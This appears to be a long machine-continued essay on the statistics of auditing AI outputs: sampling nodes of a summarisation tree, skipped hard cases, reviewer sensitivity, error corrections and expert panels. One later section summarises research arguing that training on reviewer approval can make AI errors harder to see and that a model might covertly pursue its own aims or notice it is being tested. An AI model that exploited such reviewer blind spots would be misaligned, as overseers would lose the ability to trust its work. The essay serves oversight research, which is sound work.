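To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of root summaries are wrong, the expert must audit either 59 root summaries or about 13,400 steps and find no errors. A root audit takes about 13 hours if the expert reads the whole novel and writes a summary to compare with the AI's, so 59 take about 770 hours. The step audits take 15 minutes each, or about 3,350 hours in total, which is more than four times as long.

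Sampling steps requires about 224 times as many audits as judging the root directly, because the union bound multiplies the number of audits by the number of nodes in the tree. Sampling steps therefore saves time only if judging the root directly takes longer than checking every step of its tree once. Checking all 224 steps would take 56 hours, but reading the book and summarising it takes 13.

Fifteen minutes is more than an expert needs to check a leaf. The next table assumes that checking answers against the book takes 13 hours per book however the expert divides it up, or about four minutes per leaf, and that each step above the leaves takes 15 minutes.

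| Answers checked against the book | Hours on those answers | Hours on the steps above them | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 roots | 770 | 0 | 770 |
| 180 at height 2 | 780 | 15 | 795 |
| 1,200 at height 1 | 780 | 60 | 840 |
| 12,000 leaves | 780 | 360 | 1,140 |

Under every plan, the expert reads about 60 books' worth of text, and starting lower in the tree only adds steps to check. Root audits also catch errors that no single step contains, such as the hero's reappearing sword. Step audits are better for finding which level is at fault, and many experts can divide them up.

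Longer books would not change the ranking, because reading time and the number of nodes in the tree both grow roughly in proportion to length. The ranking reverses if the difficulty of judging the whole grows faster than its length, as it might for a large codebase in which any component can affect any other. With 15-minute steps, the ranking reverses when a root audit takes more than about 57 hours. It also reverses if people who can judge a root charge more than 4.4 times as much per hour as people who can judge a step.

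The way the tree combines its answers has the largest effect on the number of audits needed. If the verdict is a weighted average, as in *PaperBench*, and the true score is well away from the pass mark, about 300 clean leaf audits can replace the 13,400. At 15 minutes each, they take 75 hours, a tenth of the time for 59 novels. This assumes that the expert already knows the work. If the 300 leaves come from 300 different papers, and each paper takes two hours to get to know (an invented figure), the total rises to 675 hours. Drawing several leaves from each paper reduces the total but makes the results more correlated.

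### What happens when the expert skips hard nodes

An average of 15 minutes can include nodes that take three hours, and an expert with a deadline will be tempted to pass over those. Suppose the expert draws 300 nodes at random, judges 240 of them, finds six errors and leaves the other 60 unjudged (all invented). The error rate among the judged nodes is 6/240, or 2.5%. The error rate in the whole sample could be anything in this range:

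- if all 60 skipped nodes are right, 6/300 = 2%;
- if all 60 are wrong, 66/300 = 22%.

These are worst-case limits, like the ones Choi and colleagues derive for unaudited outputs, and they involve no probability. The gap between them always equals the share of nodes skipped, so a bigger sample alone doesn't narrow it. If the expert draws 3,000 nodes and skips 600, the gap is still 20 percentage points. With sampling error included, the 95% upper limit for the population from which the 300 nodes came is about 26%.

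The skipped nodes are probably worse than the others. The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues' study repeatedly observed that AI solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. An expert in a hurry would skip those same steps. Replacing a hard node with another random draw does not help, because it produces 300 verdicts but hides that the sample contains too few hard nodes.

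Skipping hard nodes does even more damage to a plan that depends on a sample with no failures. If the expert can't finish three of the 59 novels, the safe course is to count them as failures. The upper limit on the share of wrong roots then rises from 5% to 12.6%, even if the other 56 summaries are perfect.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that shows how wide the worst-case limits can be in practice. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, 34% of the benchmark. They did not review the other 445, so based on their verdicts alone, the broken share could be anywhere from 34% to 95%. The upper figure is surely far too high, since the filter must have some ability to detect broken tasks. But if the engineers had also reviewed a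 random sample of 59 unflagged tasks and found none broken, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 37% of the benchmark was broken.

### Following up a random share

The same remedy works for the 60 skipped nodes. The expert draws some of them at random, say 20, and judges those 20 however long they take. Survey researchers do this with people who fail to return a questionnaire, in a method named after the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. The estimated error rate is:

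(errors found at first + nodes skipped × error rate in the follow-up) / nodes drawn

If four of the 20 are wrong, the follow-up error rate is 20%, or an estimated 12 errors among the 60. The estimate for the whole sample is (6 + 12)/300, or 6%, more than twice the rate among the nodes the expert judged at first. Choi and colleagues use an estimator of the same form for two-stage audits, adding what the first stage found to the scaled-up result from a random sample of the rest. The estimator is unbiased because every node the first stage left out is equally likely to be in the second.

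At three hours per hard node, the follow-up takes 60 hours, compared with 180 hours for all 60 nodes. Having the expert judge only some of the nodes raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval runs from 2% to 10%.

The follow-up narrows the range more if it finds no errors. If auditors check 20 of the 60 skipped nodes and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most six of the 60 are wrong, so the upper end of the range for the sample falls from 22% to 4%. A claim about the population still needs an allowance for sampling error. The rule for dividing hours among levels can also help decide how many nodes to follow up.

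The follow-up fails if the expert skips nodes again. Each of the 20 stands for three, so giving up on five of them again leaves a gap of five percentage points. Choosing the 20 that look easiest would bring back the original bias. The expert therefore has to reserve the hours before drawing the nodes. Even then, some nodes may be too hard for any expert to audit, however much time or money is spent.

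### Giving the expert an AI assistant

Letting an AI system help the expert could make audits of hard nodes much cheaper. Starace and colleagues' AI judge cost about $66 per attempt in 2025, or 16 cents per leaf, and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71%.

An assistant can also reduce how many items the expert has to check. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems and has an AI verifier check them. GPT-5.5, as the verifier, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is an excellent way to find good proofs, since the experts could ignore more than nine tenths of the candidates. It is a much weaker audit of the verifier, because 17 confirmed proofs are compatible with a false acceptance rate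 of up to 16% and don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

Helping the expert with the judgement itself is riskier. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI system to compare AI-written proofs with human ones. Two experts, with the AI's report in front of them, checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs it had classed as taking a genuinely different path. Elsewhere in the study, the experts overturned some of the AI's claims to have found an error, so they did not simply defer to it. But when an expert reads a persuasive explanation before judging, the verdict partly reflects how persuasive the explanation was, and the tagging experiment showed how strongly a model's suggestions can sway people.

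A different AI system is not an independent assistant either. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 21%, and those of two human reviewers by only 3%. If the assistant overlooks the same faults as the evaluators, it will reassure the expert where the evaluators are wrong. If this reassurance makes the expert miss half of the faults, evaluators with a 5% error rate have a 22% chance of getting through 59 audits with no fault found, more than four times the risk that the expert has promised.

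AI help is still worth having, because about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned. It matters whether experts read the AI's analysis before or after judging a task themselves. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged each task first and identified 249 broken tasks, while the AI-led review identified 200. An expert can also let the assistant add faults to the record but never remove one, so that the audit catches at least as many faults as it would have without help.

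That procedure improves the audit but saves no time, because the expert does all the reading first. The expert saves time only by relying on the assistant instead of reading, and the audit then depends on the assistant being right. An editor who needs to save that time can treat the assisted verdicts as another set of AI scores, and correct them by having an expert judge a random sample of the nodes without the assistant.

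### Direct and AI-assisted auditing compared

Choi and colleagues compared the costs of two ways to estimate an AI model's accuracy, using API prices from October 2026. In direct auditing, people check a random sample of the model's answers. In the assisted version, people check a sample only to measure how often an AI judge accepts right answers (its sensitivity, s) and wrong ones (its false-positive rate, α). The judge then assesses a large number of answers by itself. If it accepts a share q of them, the model's accuracy is:

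(q − α) / (s − α)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all answers, the estimated share of right answers is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.44/0.55, or 80%. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the numerator. Although this judge is right 88% of the time, by Choi and colleagues' formula, using the judge to estimate accuracy takes about one and a half times as many human labels as direct auditing for the same precision.

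The comparison was a simulation that used benchmark answer keys in place of human auditors. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, 8,000 from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs of judge and answerer per benchmark.

The assisted route needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. In the best case, with GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, each label was worth 1.45 direct-audit labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but each label was worth only a quarter of a direct-audit label.

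Choi and colleagues then added the cost of running the judge. For the six favourable pairs, the assisted route was cheaper only if a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. At an invented rate of $60 an hour, a 15-minute expert audit costs $15, which is above the threshold for five of the six. For the other 50 pairs, the assisted route never saves money, however expensive the expert. The precision the editor wants doesn't change the comparison, because it raises both costs in the same proportion.

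The calculation favours the judge by assuming that people can find right and wrong answers for calibration without spending time on the search, and that the judge behaves the same way throughout. The result also applies to only one correction, which can be worse than ignoring the judge, unlike the weighted correction for AI scores. The questions had answer keys, so the simulation can't show what an audit would cost when experts need hours per node and sometimes disagree.

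## What if the expert cannot judge the sampled node?

More hours don't help with every hard node. Suppose a leaf covers a sea battle, and its summary credits the captain's escape to a clever use of the wind. An expert who knows nothing about sailing might respond in one of three ways:

- **The expert admits they can't tell.** The editor can count the node as faulty or calculate worst-case limits, as for nodes skipped for lack of time. The bound becomes wider but stays valid.
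- **The expert disagrees with a colleague.** If the question has a right answer, one of them is wrong. The editor knows which node is in dispute and can treat it as unjudged.
- **The expert is sure the summary is right, and it is wrong.** The audit form records a pass that looks like any other pass.

Only the confident mistake makes the confidence bound false, because the editor has no sign that anything is missing.

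### What a clean sample is worth

*Audit sensitivity*, s, is the share of real errors in audited nodes that the expert recognises. If a share p of nodes is faulty, a random audit reports a fault with probability p × s instead of p. A clean sample of n audits therefore limits p × s to about 3/n, and the limit on p is:

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

| Audit sensitivity | Limit after 300 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a 1% limit |
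|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |
| unknown | none | no number is enough |

If s, the chance that the expert recognises a fault, is unknown, it could be zero, and every audit would come out clean even if every node were faulty. A bigger sample doesn't help, because even 30,000 clean audits are compatible with every node being faulty if the expert recognises only one fault in 10,000.

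An average sensitivity also may not show which kinds of fault the expert misses. An expert who always notices invented characters but never notices mistakes about sailing might have an overall sensitivity of 50%. The 2% limit would still hold, but the remaining faults would all be about sailing, and the same expert would not find them by auditing the tree again.

### Correcting the count

When the expert does report faults, a correction from medical testing can allow for their mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. The expert reports a fault either because the node has one and they recognise it, or because they wrongly fail a sound node. If f is the share of sound nodes that they wrongly fail, then:

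reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Choi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to correct an AI judge.

The correction works poorly when errors are rare, because f can then be as large as the error rate. Suppose an expert with 50% sensitivity reports faults in 12 of 300 audits, or 4%. If f is 2%, the estimated fault rate is 4.2%. If f is 3%, the estimate is 2.1%, and if f is 5%, it is −2.2%, which is impossible. To know f to within one percentage point, the editor would need to test the expert on almost 800 nodes already known to be sound.

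Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a real example in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%. The corrected prevalence estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been about −1%.

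Unlike a blood test, an auditor can look again at each reported fault. Few nodes fail, so this takes little time, and most of the failures may be false alarms. If 1% of nodes are faulty, s is 50% and f is 2%, only one reported fault in five is real, by the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Once a second look has removed the false alarms, the estimate is the confirmed rate divided by s. Missed faults are harder to deal with because they are scattered among the hundreds of nodes that passed.

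The editor still needs to estimate s from faults like those in the tree. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable information about a test's accuracy may be the biggest barrier to using the correction.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to measure how many their reviewers catch. In one trial, described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a similar study with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

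These figures don't directly measure audit sensitivity. A reviewer who has found three serious flaws has reason enough to reject a paper and may stop looking. An expert auditing one node has much less to read and needs to notice only one fault to fail it. But reviewers are qualified and work without the author's help, in conditions close to those of a direct expert audit, and they still missed most of the flaws.

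People also make mistakes on narrower questions. In the check of *Mind2Web 2*, the human was wrong in most disagreements with the AI judge, and in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers and the AI-led review must have disagreed about at least 49 tasks. Sensitivity, the share of real faults caught, can't be calculated from either audit because nobody knows how many faults both sides missed.

Agreement between experts has the same limitation. Two experts who pass every node always agree, even if they have missed every fault. Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each book in their final test and rate the models' summaries. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which summary was better. If each comparison has a right answer, one labeller is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If their errors are independent, each is right about 89% of the time.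 If they share mistakes, their accuracy could be much lower.

The closest evidence on people checking AI work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent as it wrote short Python functions. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent introduce a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

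Participants recognised the defect in 30 of 71 cases and fixed it in 28. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in faulty code as in repaired code, so asking them how sure they were would have done little to identify the misses.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 of those 65, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. One billing function ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, but testing a cancelled charge would not, so finding it depended on thinking of the right case.

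Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one. With a sensitivity of 8%, 300 clean audits would only put an upper bound of about 12% on the share of nodes with that kind of fault. Experience helped, but the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57% of their defects. The participants were not experts working without time pressure. They could also ask the agent for help, which a direct expert audit forbids, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes.

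The order of tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, a clean sample is less reassuring, because an expert auditing a good evaluator sees one sound node after another and may be more likely to miss a defect.

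Checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a separate study with 192 people, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. The participants lacked specialist knowledge and the model was a version of GPT-4, so the results may not carry over to experts.

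Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, which is a concern for any audit that relies on the expert knowing more than the evaluator.

### Why planted errors may flatter the expert

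The editor could measure sensitivity during the audit by mixing 20 nodes with planted faults into the 300 genuine nodes. Suppose the expert passes all the genuine nodes and catches all 20 planted faults. If the editor splits the 5% risk evenly between the two measurements, they can conclude that s is at least 83% and that at most 1.5% of nodes are faulty. If the expert catches only ten planted faults, s could be as low as 27%, and the limit on faulty nodes rises to 4.5%. The planted faults might also keep the expert alert.

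The calculation assumes that the expert recognises genuine faults as often as planted ones, which is probably too optimistic. Whoever plants an error has to think of it, so it is likely to be a kind of error that people know about. A planted error also has to be clearly wrong to make the test fair, whereas a genuine fault may be a slight shift of emphasis that matters. And genuine faults have often survived earlier checks that removed the obvious ones.

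People also look harder when they expect a trap. In the coding experiment, participants recognised 31% of silent defects in their first three tasks. After seeing their results, they recognised 54% in the next three. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said the feedback had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* mentions a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies appear to be genuine, whereas the errors in the *BMJ* trial were planted, and reviewers there found 30% of them. The difference is only weak evidence that planted errors are easier to find, because reviewers may notice incomplete reporting and not bother to mention it.

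Planted errors can also be too hard to spot. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their defects to pass the automatic checks, so ordinary coding mistakes may be easier to see. The editor should therefore plant several kinds of error, report the sensitivity for each, and draw conclusions only about those kinds.

Genuine faults would give a better measure, but collecting them takes a lot of work. A second team could audit some nodes much more thoroughly, and the editor could then see which of that team's findings the expert had missed. If 1% of nodes are faulty, the team would need to examine about 2,000 nodes to find 20 faults. Even then, the result would measure the expert's sensitivity only to faults that the second team could see.

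### Are AI errors becoming harder to see?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not covertly pursuing aims of its own. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work. Even so, they argue, the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong, for these reasons:

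1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them.
2. AI systems work differently from people, so their errors may not resemble human ones, and reviewers may not know what to look for.
3. Splitting a hard question into parts leaves some parts that are still matters of judgement, on which human judgement may be systematically flawed.
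4. The parts share hidden errors, so combining them as if they were independent produces false confidence.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In AI safety, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

Training a model on reviewers' approval can lower their sensitivity, which is the share of its errors they catch. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Their sensitivity is 74%. If training eliminates exactly the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. Reviewers will catch about 9 of those 26, so their sensitivity falls to 35% although their skill hasn't changed. An editor who still used the old figure would set the limit on faults at less than half its proper level.

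The model also makes far fewer errors than before, 26 instead of 100. Training on approval therefore doesn't have to make the work worse, but it makes the work look better than it is, because reviewers now catch nine errors, down from 74. Training could also teach the model to present an error more persuasively instead of correcting it, a risk not included in these numbers.

This is the best-supported of the four premises, because it follows from how the training works. It applies directly to the book tree, whose model Wu and colleagues trained on labellers' approval of single steps. The expert's best defence is to have information that the labellers lacked, such as the rest of the novel.

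*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers another defence, which is to train and test against something other than approval. Its agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce one known problem at a time, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users, and benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether each method works. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. This is a good answer for problems that people already know how to measure. For other problems, somebody still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and an expert can be confidently wrong about that too.

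**Unfamiliar errors.** This premise has the least evidence of the four. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The example is plausible, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. Strange mistakes can also be easy to spot. Labellers noticed when the book model put characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy into its summary of the prequel.

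A safety assessment might require deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the model being assessed. Splitting that question further doesn't produce parts whose answers an expert can simply look up. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

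Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about empirical safety research. He thinks much of it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that science corrects itself well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. The premise that experts can judge the sampled node is therefore strong for some nodes and weak for others, and an audit can show which by recording where experts disagree or decline to judge.

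Papers that depend on the same assumption can all be misleading at once. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, that probability is about 10%.

The union bound for the book tree still holds here, because it doesn't depend on how errors are related. But it applies only when a wrong verdict requires a faulty step that somebody could recognise. Confidence in a safety assessment comes from the number of separate results, so the dependence between them matters a great deal. An expert who accepts the assumption shared by all ten papers will pass every one of them.

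A reader of the LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this with the models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Those models used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how defaults were related. Each model looked sound on its own, but the combined position failed when prices fell.

Another reader thought the paper overstated the danger of false confidence. This reader expected people to know that AI research contains mistakes and to trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted research. The experiments on oversight give some reason to doubt this. Many participants were confident in bad work even though they knew that the automatic checks were incomplete or that the model was sometimes wrong. Researchers may be more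 cautious, but to discount AI work by the right amount, they would need to know how many of its errors they miss.

A third reader, who tests physical AI systems, argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many a test has covered, and turn each newly discovered failure into a routine check. The reader conceded that this doesn't fix shared errors and that nobody can prove the list complete.

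This argument does not yield an estimate of audit sensitivity, but it is a good reason for an editor not to assume that sensitivity is high, and to measure it again whenever the evaluators have had more training.

### Splitting further, or asking more experts

If a node is hard because it is long, splitting it again can help. A node that mixes sailing with court politics can become two nodes for two specialists. But the new nodes need a step that combines them, and each part loses context, as when the book model mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. If the node is hard because it requires judgement, splitting usually moves the difficulty to the combining step, which still requires deciding whether the parts cover the question and how much weight each deserves.

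A panel helps only if its members miss different faults. Three experts who each catch half of all faults will together catch 87.5% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they all miss the same ones. If two of the three must agree before a node fails the audit, the panel catches only 50% even when their misses are independent. The editor should therefore investigate any fault that even one member reports.

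The coding experiment suggests that different people would tend to miss the same defects. If three people had tried each task, at least one would have fixed the defect about 98% of the time in the billing task and 22% of the time in the hardest task, an average of 60%. Treating both tasks as equally hard would have given an estimate of 80%.

A panel of experts cannot catch an error that their whole field shares. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have passed a paper that assumed the aether existed.

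### Experts who can only rule options out

Sometimes an expert can't identify the right answer but can tell that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

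For each question, the evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist in that option whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the right answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator checks whether the AI chose that option.

A right answer is never ruled out if the specialists are reliable. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and each of them is equally likely to be the one that the specialist saw. So a wrong answer is ruled out one time in K − 1, and the estimate is:

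AI error rate = (K − 1) × share of AI answers ruled out

The method in effect has a known sensitivity of 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options. With four options, it detects a third of the AI's errors on average, so if specialists rule out the AI's answer in 10 of 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 3 × 3.3%, or 10%. If they rule out none of the 300, the upper limit on the error rate is 3% instead of 1%.

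The evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial answers to match the precision of full answers, where K is the number of answer options and A is the AI's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the evaluator needs 3.2 times as many with four options and 9.9 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues tested the approach on medical and financial benchmarks and found that it could evaluate language models without an answer key.

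An editor could use this method for some leaves by asking, for instance, which of four causes explains the prisoner's escape. The list must contain exactly one right answer, and the evaluator has to choose the option at random, because a specialist who picks the easiest one to reject will bias the estimate. A free-text summary doesn't come with a list of options, and whoever writes the list decides which mistakes the audit can detect. The method also assumes that specialists are right whenever they reject an option, so a confidently wrong expert is still a problem.

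### Proofs that a computer can check

If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer does most of the expert's checking and catches effectively 100% of invalid steps.

Much AI mathematics is still released without such a check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with computer-checkable code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). The other roughly 400 depend on human readers. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the 722 over a sign error.

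The three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts count only errors that someone found within a day, so more of the manuscripts may be wrong. An expert audit could limit how many of the 400 without code are wrong. If referees read 59 of them at random and found no errors, we could be 95% confident that at most 5% of the 400 are wrong, or at most 10% if referees recognise only half of all errors. At the rate of the referees in the *First Proof* exercise, reading the 59 once would take between 30 and 44 working days.

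For the manuscripts with code, an expert still has to read the formal statement, and can be confidently wrong about whether it matches the question the mathematicians meant to ask. Few other subjects have formal statements.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can reveal faults that no expert recognised. If the publisher releases the novel and readers write in about the sword that returned from the bottom of the sea, the editor learns that the verdict was wrong. After a year, the editor can also assess how sensitive the audits were by checking which of the reported faults lay in nodes that the expert had passed.

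However, readers' letters are not a random sample. A popular book attracts more complaints than an obscure one, and a fault that readers don't notice never appears in the record. An outcome may also show that the root was wrong without showing which node caused the error.

When a mistake could do serious harm, waiting may be unacceptable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Fully releasing a system and seeing what happens is the most direct test and also the most dangerous. Safer tests use a weaker model or a simulated setting, but then somebody has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

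Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on settled questions. An AI system can work on research problems whose answers became known only after its training data ended, and experts who don't know the answers can review its results. This measures how often experts miss AI errors, without anyone having to wait or take a risk. However, people have already managed to solve these problems, so they may be easier to judge than the problems where the audit is most needed.
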